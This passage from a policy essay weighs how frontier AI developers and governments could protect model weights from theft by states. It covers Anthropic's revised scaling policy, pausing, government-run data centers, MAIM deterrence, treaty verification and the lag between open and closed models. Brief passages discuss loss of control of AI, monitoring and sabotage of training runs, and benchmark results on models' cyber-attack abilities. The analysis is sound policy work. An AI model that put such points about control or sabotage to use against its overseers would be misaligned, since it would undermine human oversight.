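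The calculation also counts only the harm from the first theft, which makes the case look stronger than it is. Different states may steal from different developers, and each additional state with a weapons-capable model adds to the danger. When one developer improves its security, the expected number of thefts falls by 18 percent, from 0.5 to 0.41, while the chance of at least one theft falls by 14 percent.

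If the stolen model could help a state design a pandemic pathogen, many people would accept a large burden to reduce the chance of that by six points. Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 would occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and a similar commitment seems well worth a six-point reduction. A pause of several years would be harder to justify, because rivals would overtake the paused company and states would then want to steal the rivals' newer, less protected models. The case against binding one developer therefore depends on Karnofsky's claim about the burden of security as well as the arithmetic about its benefit.

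### When Anthropic would still hold back

An appendix to the current policy sets out what Anthropic will do depending on its competitors. It contains three commitments:

- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, in line with its recommendations for the industry. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
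- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

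The first two commitments apply when a company is the only one at the frontier and when everyone else is already careful. According to the arithmetic, these are the two situations where one company's security has the greatest effect, so the commitments are a well-designed response to a collective action problem.

For weapons, however, the commitments depend on the wrong capability. Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model as one that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research, meaning that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that it would coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress plausibly due to automation. A model could help design a new pathogen well before it crossed that threshold. If Anthropic were the only company with such a pathogen-capable model, neither of the first two commitments would apply, and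 its plan would still be ASL-3 or better. The company writes that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, so it might do more. But the arithmetic favors acting alone when a company leads in weapons-relevant capability, and in that case the policy leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Williams and Freund point out that earlier versions also made exceptions. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer were about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all of the old commitments were conditional in principle. Version 3.0 changed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could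 lower them if others fell short, but it now begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Other developers have similar clauses. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. In its February 2025 framework, Google described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google took much the same position a year before Anthropic did and drew far less criticism, probably because few people had thought of its framework as a binding promise.

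### Objections to the change

Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix leaves out the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong competitor with worse safety. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead as long as it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Karnofsky answers that the commitments are meant to signal intentions, not to solve the coordination problem. He argues that companies know little about each other's safeguards or unreleased models, so a stricter rule could force a pause that nobody thinks is useful. This is a fair defense of leaving the case open, but commercial pressure is greatest in that case, and the public would have only Anthropic's judgment to rely on.

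When Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk that other developers already pose, the policy requires it to compare its safeguards with theirs in a published Risk Report, which both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models and helped develop the idea of such policies, suggested stronger disclosure in 2023. It said a company using this kind of exception should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky would now soften that language, because he expects a long period in which companies can't show that the risk is low but nobody can make a convincing case that it is high.

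Mowshowitz also asks who decides whether an argument for safety is "strong". For now, each company decides for itself. Anthropic accepts that this is a weakness and writes that third parties should eventually judge such arguments for all leading developers. Until they do, no one enforces the recommendation of roughly SL4, and a company could persuade itself that something weaker is enough.

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the removal of the pause commitment, mainly because they thought a company without one is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators, and pausing to keep it would have been a credible signal of danger. They think a published report that admits high risk while justifying deployment would not have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the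 change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

They came to a more favorable view by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky likewise wrote that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly by itself because of such a policy.

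Some critics accept that state-level security was out of reach but still object to how Anthropic handled the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied to Karnofsky that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some had said that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it could not. Habryka had always thought this unachievable, and he believes the promise led others into bad strategy. When people told him that America had to build powerful AI before China, he answered that China would steal the weights, and they replied that Anthropic had committed to preventing that. If he is right, a security requirement that no one can meet does harm even before a model reaches the threshold, because people plan as though someone will meet it. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression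 that it had bound itself.

One of Williams and Freund's criticisms applies even if the collective action argument is entirely correct. A company that says only joint action can solve the problem should push hard for laws that bring it about, and in March 2026 they thought Anthropic was doing less than its own argument required. The company has since done more. In November, Amodei outlined possible legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Protecting weights against theft is not one of the five, although audits could cover it.

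Williams and Freund also list inexpensive promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals. This seems right. The collective action argument is about measures that make a company fall behind its rivals, and it is no reason to avoid a minimum level of spending on security research. Anthropic has made some progress without such a promise. By April 2026 it had launched its "moonshot" projects, which explore unconventional ways to protect against the best-resourced attackers, and had set more detailed goals for them.

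Two companies slowed down later in 2026, which complicates the prediction that no company would do so alone. In August, OpenAI interrupted some of its training over cyber capabilities, under a framework that still required it to halt. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety and security measures could keep up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay in training as well. Amodei still called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic's slowdown was voluntary and the company can end it at any time. It shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but it does little to prevent theft, because a model that Anthropic has trained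 but not released is still on its servers, where a state could steal it.

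## The case for stopping, or for bringing in the state

Some people think a model that can help state weapons programs needs protection against theft by states, even if no company can provide it. They think either the company should not have the model or a government should guard it. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon face this choice. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of both companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the reviews put them at or just below level three of five. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says the scale is RAND's. If so, level three is not meant to stop states.

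### Not training the model

A developer that cannot protect a weapons-capable model can still prevent foreign states from stealing it by not training it, or by deleting it before anyone takes a copy. Anthropic's 2025 policy took this approach at a lower threshold, with deletion as the last resort if the company could not meet ASL-3. Similarly, laboratories that study dangerous pathogens do not grow organisms that their buildings cannot contain.

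The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a much broader stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call on governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development on demand. They would eventually use it for a worldwide halt that might last decades. Their main fear is that people will lose control of AI, but they also rate the risk of misuse, including biological weapons, as low under a halt and high if governments keep regulating lightly. Because a halt would leave existing models in place, their research agenda for it includes the security of model weights.

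Some company leaders also want to slow AI development. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He too was writing about keeping AI under control rather than protecting it from theft.

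A developer worried only about theft could stop for a shorter time, until it has the security it needs. The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposed a two-to-three-year national effort in an essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* focuses on what a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings, hardware and the organization to run them. A company that starts on these only when a model nears the threshold will have to choose between a long pause and a poorly protected model.

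The developer may also learn too late that a model can help weapons programs, because it can test for this properly only once the model exists. By then there are weights to protect, along with copies saved during training. Deleting them would waste the money spent on training, and that prospect would add to the pressure on testers that Karnofsky described. A rule against training such models therefore has to rely on forecasts, and if the forecasts are cautious, the rule will block some harmless models.

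Anthropic has at least delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Delaying pre-training, unlike delaying release, means the model has no finished weights to steal during the delay.

The main objection to stopping is that rivals will continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus among American AI leaders that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can slow down alone. Anthropic dropped its own pledge for a similar reason. The objection is strong when the rival is another American company. If that company trains a similar model six months later and guards it badly, a foreign state can steal that model instead, and the pause will have delayed the theft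 by six months.

The argument that a company should keep developing its models to stay ahead of a rival such as China is weaker if the rival can steal the weights, because the lead may not last. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) likens building such systems without adequate security to handing them to America's adversaries. After a theft, the company would still have the model and the skills to build the next one. But the more a state depends on theft to keep up, the more a pause by the companies it steals from would slow it down too.

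### Keeping the model inside the company

A company could instead train the model and never release it. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to train new ones at all. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

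OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It said its responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The employees were mainly worried about controlling the models, but Anthropic's reply is also correct about theft. To use a model internally, a company has to load the weights onto working machines and give staff and automated agents access to the model. Anthropic already does this. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release a model it calls "Model 2" but used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. A spy could target the same employees, suppliers and buildings to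 steal those weights as to steal a commercial model's.

Keeping a model for internal use closes off some routes to theft. A model without customers can run on an isolated network, and outsiders can't buy its answers to train a copy. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that nobody can extract its weights or other sensitive information. The company therefore has to actually isolate the model, which is harder if its engineers want agents that search the web and work on live software.

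The models a company holds back may be its most capable, and so the ones a state most wants. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that China could use stolen internal models to strengthen its military and economy, and that companies cannot secure these models alone. Keeping a model secret may even reduce the pressure on a company to secure it, since outsiders can't ask how well the company guards a model they don't know exists.

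A company could store such a model more safely by taking the weights offline, encrypting them and dividing the key among several people. This would block most remote attacks, but the company couldn't use the model while it was in storage, so this is close to not having it.

### What a government could add

*When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2025) calls asking commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state "a recipe for failure". Nevo points out in his IFP essay that a company bears only a fraction of the harm when its systems are compromised, and that competition discourages it from spending heavily on security. A subsidy or a common rule could fix that. But a company also needs things it can't buy, because they depend on legal powers or secret intelligence. The last column below draws mainly on Nevo's proposals.

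| Need | What a company can do alone | What a government could add |
|---|---|---|
| Counterintelligence | Watch its own staff and networks | Spy on the services that are planning the theft |
| Personnel vetting | Check references and public records | Run deeper background checks, and change employment law to allow them |
| Secure sites | Build guarded data centers | Share restricted anti-tamper technology and provide military protection |
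| Warnings of attacks | Learn from its own incidents and from security firms | Give classified warnings to employees with security clearances |
| Authority over suppliers | Choose suppliers and inspect what they deliver | Trace parts from factory to data center and set security rules for the whole chain |

Warnings may be the most valuable of these. A company knows only about the attacks it detects, but an intelligence agency with a source inside the attacking service might learn of an operation before it begins. Nevo also wants the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA to test strategically important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception. Some tests would start with an employee's credentials. Without these tests, a company would have little evidence that its defenses work against a leading cyber power.

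Government vetting would be slow and might exclude many of the best researchers. A standard US background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, and by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China. Strict rules could also drive people away. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, said that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replies that SL5 would impose its most extreme requirements only on small groups, because most lab work does not require direct access to the full weights. If he is right, a company could vet those groups thoroughly and exempt most of its researchers.

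### From protected companies to a national project

The least intrusive option is for companies to keep running their own sites with government help. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (January 2026) asks for information on how to secure advanced AI systems and lists the theft of weights among the threats. The War on the Rocks proposal would add obligations that increase with risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, safety evaluations would be mandatory for riskier ones, and the state would enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights.

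Nevo proposes that the government own some of the data centers. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would start with small pilot sites and then lead the construction of full-scale SL5 data centers. Companies would help operate them, on the model of the national laboratories. He estimates the cost at tens of billions of dollars.

RAND has since designed such a site. According to its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), builders could construct SL5 facilities today with proven technology. Each would keep its systems strictly separate and use links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. Users would have to accept limited connections, fixed software and tight entry restrictions, so RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

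These plans protect the model only after training. RAND's centers run trained models, and Nevo's pilot sites would not support pre-training either. He suggests using the pilots as emergency shelters for models that turn out, once trained, to need protection. But a state with a foothold in the company's ordinary training cluster could copy the weights before they reached the shelter. Preventing this would require securing the training site to the same standard, and training is a much larger operation in which researchers constantly change the software.

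A national project would also bring training under government protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, arguing that private labs could not keep their secrets from China. Later that year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). At the end of 2026, private companies were still building the leading American models.

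A government that took over the AI companies would inherit their hardware and staff. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project built from existing parts could have Chinese backdoors deep in its data centers, and that insider threats are a big problem in American labs. Isolating the same chips and people would remove neither danger. The Manhattan Project isolated its scientists at Los Alamos and controlled their contact with the outside world, but Soviet spies still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb.

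Every hostile intelligence service would also concentrate on a single project, but that does not necessarily make it more vulnerable to theft than several companies. In the earlier illustration, five equally exposed developers had a 41 percent chance of at least one theft. A single project would be safer if its own chance were lower, but only if it replaced the companies. If all five carried on with comparable models, adding a project with even a 1 percent chance of theft would raise the chance of at least one theft slightly, to 42 percent.

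Barnett and Scher oppose a US national project, although they rate its risk of misuse, the danger at issue here, as low. They reason that a single project could apply safeguards centrally and limit the spread of the technology. But they rate the risks of loss of control, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high, and they list power grabs among the possible failures. Someone concerned only about theft could read these ratings as support for the project, so the case against it depends on how much weight the other dangers get.

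The host government may also have weapons programs, and protecting the weights from foreign states would not stop it from using the model in them. Many Americans might accept this from a government that already has nuclear weapons, but other countries would have reason to worry. A jointly run site offers some protection if the company and the government each hold part of the key and neither can run the model alone.

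### Deterrence in place of secrecy

Rivals might not let a national project finish. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI far beyond human ability could give one country lasting dominance or escape its control. They expect other powers to sabotage a project before it gets that far. Those powers might secretly degrade its training runs and, if that failed, openly attack its data centers. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each country refrains from a bid for dominance because it knows its rivals can sabotage the attempt.

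The three consider security against a superpower implausible, and they treat the theft of weights as one step in a series of escalating actions between states. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) calls SL5 "a remarkably daunting task" and arguably much less crucial than security against terrorists and insiders, which he puts at SL3 or SL4. He reasons that powerful states can deter each other, but nobody can reliably deter terrorists. SL4 would still be demanding, since it means withstanding most ordinary state operations.

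Deterrence of this kind conflicts with state-proof security because it works only if each state can see the other's progress and interfere with it. Barnett and Scher conclude that security at the main projects would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough to let rival states in. A developer that reached SL5 would weaken the deterrent. Rivals might also see a hardened, isolated data center as a sign of a bid for dominance and attack it before it was ready.

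Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the threat to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, is a poor substitute for secure weights when the concern is weapons uplift. A state that has quietly copied a model and is using it in a weapons laboratory is not making such a bid, and sabotaging one data center would not destroy every copy. Ordinary deterrence would still apply, because a government that used a new pathogen would risk retaliation. That risk may be enough to restrain a great power that has gone decades without using its nuclear weapons. Deterrence is less effective against laboratory accidents, or against a state that passes the weapon to someone else.

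MAIM may also be hard to sustain. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect progress in hardware and algorithms to make MAIM temporary, and note that it works only if the key people already believe in it. They add that deterrence would still leave more time to solve technical problems. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right stabilizing measures could turn this impulse to sabotage into deterrence.

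### Agreements between states

Secrecy can increase the danger even if nobody intends to attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Each may then take the other's precautions as preparation for a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, and they want the United States to avoid provoking such a race.

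A government could reduce the alarm by being open about where its data centers are and what they do, while keeping the weights secure. Hendrycks suggests that an AI system could inspect a rival's code and report only whether it complies with the rules. An agreement between states could build on this limited openness.

The effect of an agreement on the security requirement would depend on its terms. If the major powers stopped training models past the state-level weapons threshold, there would be no new ones to steal. If they allowed such models under inspection, they might have less reason to steal from one another, but foreign inspectors would be working close to the weights.

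*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what inspectors could check. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras, which requires access to the building but not to the model. Checking that nobody is secretly training a large model is harder. One method is to re-run part of a country's declared work in a data center that both sides trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order. The parties could test each other's models by running them inside protected sections of a chip, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

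Strong weight security matters most for an agreement on how states may use their models. Inspectors can monitor a model's use only if they know where every copy is, and a stolen copy could run anywhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose strong security to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data center, and they list protection against theft among the work that has to start early. A ban on training would depend less on weight security, but would still depend on it somewhat. A state that stole a capable model before the ban could keep adapting it with far less computing power than training a new one would take, and inspectors looking for large training runs might miss that.

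Scher and Thiergart also consider whether the United States could do without a treaty and govern frontier AI through domestic law, at least in the short term, if export controls preserved its lead in chips and very strong security kept the weights from getting out. Someone who doubts that companies can protect their weights therefore has a reason to want a treaty, but would also have to explain how the treaty's inspectors could rely on those weights staying in place.

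Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development. The statement, as quoted by Willison (2026), calls for an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools would address the objection that rivals would continue while others paused, provided the tools could detect cheating. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could spread a forbidden training run over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small data centers. They estimate that most of the verification methods they describe still need years of research and development.

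## The case that spreading capability makes state-proof security less valuable

Treaty inspections, government data centers and SL5 security would all take years to set up. In that time, another developer may publish a model as capable as the protected one, and a state that wants help with weapons could download it instead of stealing the protected weights. On this view, protecting the weights only delays the state's access. The delay depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a capability first appearing in a leading closed model and appearing in one that others can obtain or build. If the lag is only a few months, an expensive effort to prevent theft may achieve little.

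People who hold this view can still think the models are dangerous. When anyone can download a weapons-capable model, every government and terrorist group can have it, which is more dangerous than a single theft. But one company's security then does less to reduce the danger.

### A simple model of the time that security buys

The benefit of preventing a theft is roughly

*H* × (*L* − *t*),

where *H* is the expected harm from each month of hostile access, *L* is the capability lag in months, and *t* is the month in which the theft would have happened. Both *L* and *t* count from the day the company finishes the weights. Security can only make a theft less likely, so a security program that lowers the chance of theft by *d* is worth its cost *C* if

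*d* × *H* × (*L* − *t*) > *C*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that hostile access does an expected $1 billion of harm a month, that the theft would come two months after training, and that a $2 billion security program would cut the chance of theft from 50 percent to 10 percent. Whether the program is worth its cost then depends heavily on how long the state would take to get the same capability without stealing it.

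| | Lag of 18 months | Lag of 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile access avoided if the theft fails | 16 months | 2 months |
| Harm avoided if the theft fails | $16 billion | $2 billion |
| Expected benefit of the program | $6.4 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Benefit minus cost | $4.4 billion gain | $1.2 billion loss |
| Monthly harm at which the program breaks even | about $0.3 billion | $2.5 billion |

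The longer lag is four and a half times the shorter one, but its benefit is eight times as large, because the two months before the theft are subtracted from both lags.

Security can be worth its cost even when the lag is short, if the harm is large enough. If each month of access carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the expected harm would be $10 billion a month. With a lag of four months, the security program would then be worth $40 billion, four times its cost. People who agree about the lag can therefore still disagree about security if they disagree about how much a model would help a weapons program.

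Security can also take time to build. A company with a four-month lead that stops for two years to build SL5 security will probably finish long after someone else has published an equivalent model.

The example charges the whole cost of security to one model, although guarded buildings and vetted staff would also protect later models. If the company finished a new model every four months, and each gave weapons programs as much new help as the last, a two-year security program would cover six models. It would avoid an expected $4.8 billion of harm at a cost of $2 billion, even with the short lag. The argument from spreading capability is therefore much stronger against a crash effort to guard one model than against a lasting investment in security.

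The formula also leaves out any harm that a theft causes after everyone has the capability. For example, a state that used its head start to finish a weapon would still have the weapon.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones as of December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from the public release of the first closed model that scored at least as well to the release of the open model's weights. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows daily until someone publishes a better open model, so by December 3 it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days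 behind. Most of the earlier flagship releases that Raschka lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

The estimated lag depends partly on how one matches the models, because scores jump from one release to the next and two models rarely have the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 describes three options. Comparing the trailing model with the next closed model above it makes the lag look shorter, and comparing it with the next one below makes it look longer. The third option is to fit smooth curves to both groups. Raschka's method uses the closed model at or above the open one's score, so it tends to give a shorter lag.

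The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by four months, averaged over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It counted an open model as caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap in scores, 8 points, is about seven months of progress, so the six-month figure seems closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

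The choice of tests matters even more. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April. According to the developer's own results, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used nine benchmarks it had chosen in advance, two of them not public, and found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

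CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The gap was small on one mathematics contest, where DeepSeek scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, but much larger on an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, where DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

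Other comparisons have found the same difference between public and private tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models lag by four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. A weapons program would use the model on its own problems, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

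Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, using data from METR. It found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, which means that the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open models could. CAISI's next major evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that this Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

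| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model with closed models, on a general index | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | The same, averaged over each day on a different index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with US models, including on private tests | About 6 months |
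| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with US models, including on private tests | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, on private benchmarks only | 8 to 10 months |

All of these figures are far below the 18 months in the first column of the worked example, but the difference between three months and ten still matters a great deal. If the model is stolen two months after training, a figure of three months means one month of hostile access, and a figure of ten months means eight.

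### What states can build for themselves

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is easily confused with the lag between China and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model that led Epoch's index in that period was American.

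Some widely reported figures make the gap sound smaller because they measure differences in scores rather than how long China would take to catch up. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put the performance gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 percent. As the DeepSeek results show, two models can have nearly the same score on an easy test and be far apart on a hard one.

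China's government could also have access to models that Chinese companies have not published. Alibaba, for example, offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as online services, according to Epoch AI's data. So the relevant lag for China is its best developer's, whether or not that developer releases the weights.

Few other states have this option. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind leading models, and that the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. They conclude that countries with little existing AI capability can control how they run and use models but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. They recommend open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to foreign services, and a weapons program could use them for the same reason. How long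 security can delay a moderately resourced state, the kind that Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold described, therefore depends mainly on what Chinese and American companies choose to publish.

### Lag on weapons-relevant tasks

General benchmarks test mathematics, programming and scientific knowledge. A state considering theft would care about pathogen design or chemical synthesis, and open models could be much further behind in those areas, or hardly behind.

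The most detailed measurements of a dangerous ability concern cyberattacks. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months old on the short tasks and nearly seven months old on the simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the newer GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on Epoch's own cyber index.

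An open model can be much further behind the best closed models on the hardest tasks than it is on average. By Raschka's general measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome was running code of the model's own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best closed models did it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A state program with expert staff needs help with the steps its experts find hardest, so the gap on the hardest tasks is probably the relevant one.

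A model's skill at cyberattacks is also a poor proxy for its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. UK AISI warns that its results do not measure the lag on other capabilities. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes a biology test, in which the model answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so it shows how readily the model answers but not how useful its help would be. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 at most nine percentage points behind the best closed model on two general science benchmarks. Those benchmarks use questions with known answers, whereas a state program would want help with problems that nobody has solved.

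Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 in May 2025, shows how much this uncertainty matters. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that year because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. In July, Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 model that now scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4 on Epoch AI's index, although the margins of error overlap. If general ability is a good guide to weapons uplift, ASL-3 kept this level of help from thieves for about two months. Otherwise, the Qwen model may have been much less useful for weapons, and the protection may have lasted far longer.

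A developer could reduce this uncertainty by running the same weapons tests on its own model and the best open-weight model, after training the refusals out of both. The results would show whether a thief would gain anything beyond what the open model already offers for free. Repeating the tests on each new open model would show how many months open models trail the developer's on the tasks that matter. The results would be less certain for state programs than for novices, because the tests for state programs are weaker.

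### Why the delay may be longer than it looks

All these measurements count the lag from a closed model's release, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open equivalent appears four months after the release, the real lag is ten months. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI gives unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

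This objection has become stronger as Anthropic and others hold more models back. Keeping a model private may also slow its imitators, since they can't distill it. For such a model, the published figures are at best a lower limit on the time that security would gain.

The lag could also grow if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and automation doubles its pace, while its follower's pace stays the same. After a year, the leader has made 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower 12, so the lead has grown from four months to 16. A theft would then do more damage than the simple formula implies, because a state that stole the model doing the research could use it to speed up its own research, if it had enough computing power, and would reach every later capability sooner.

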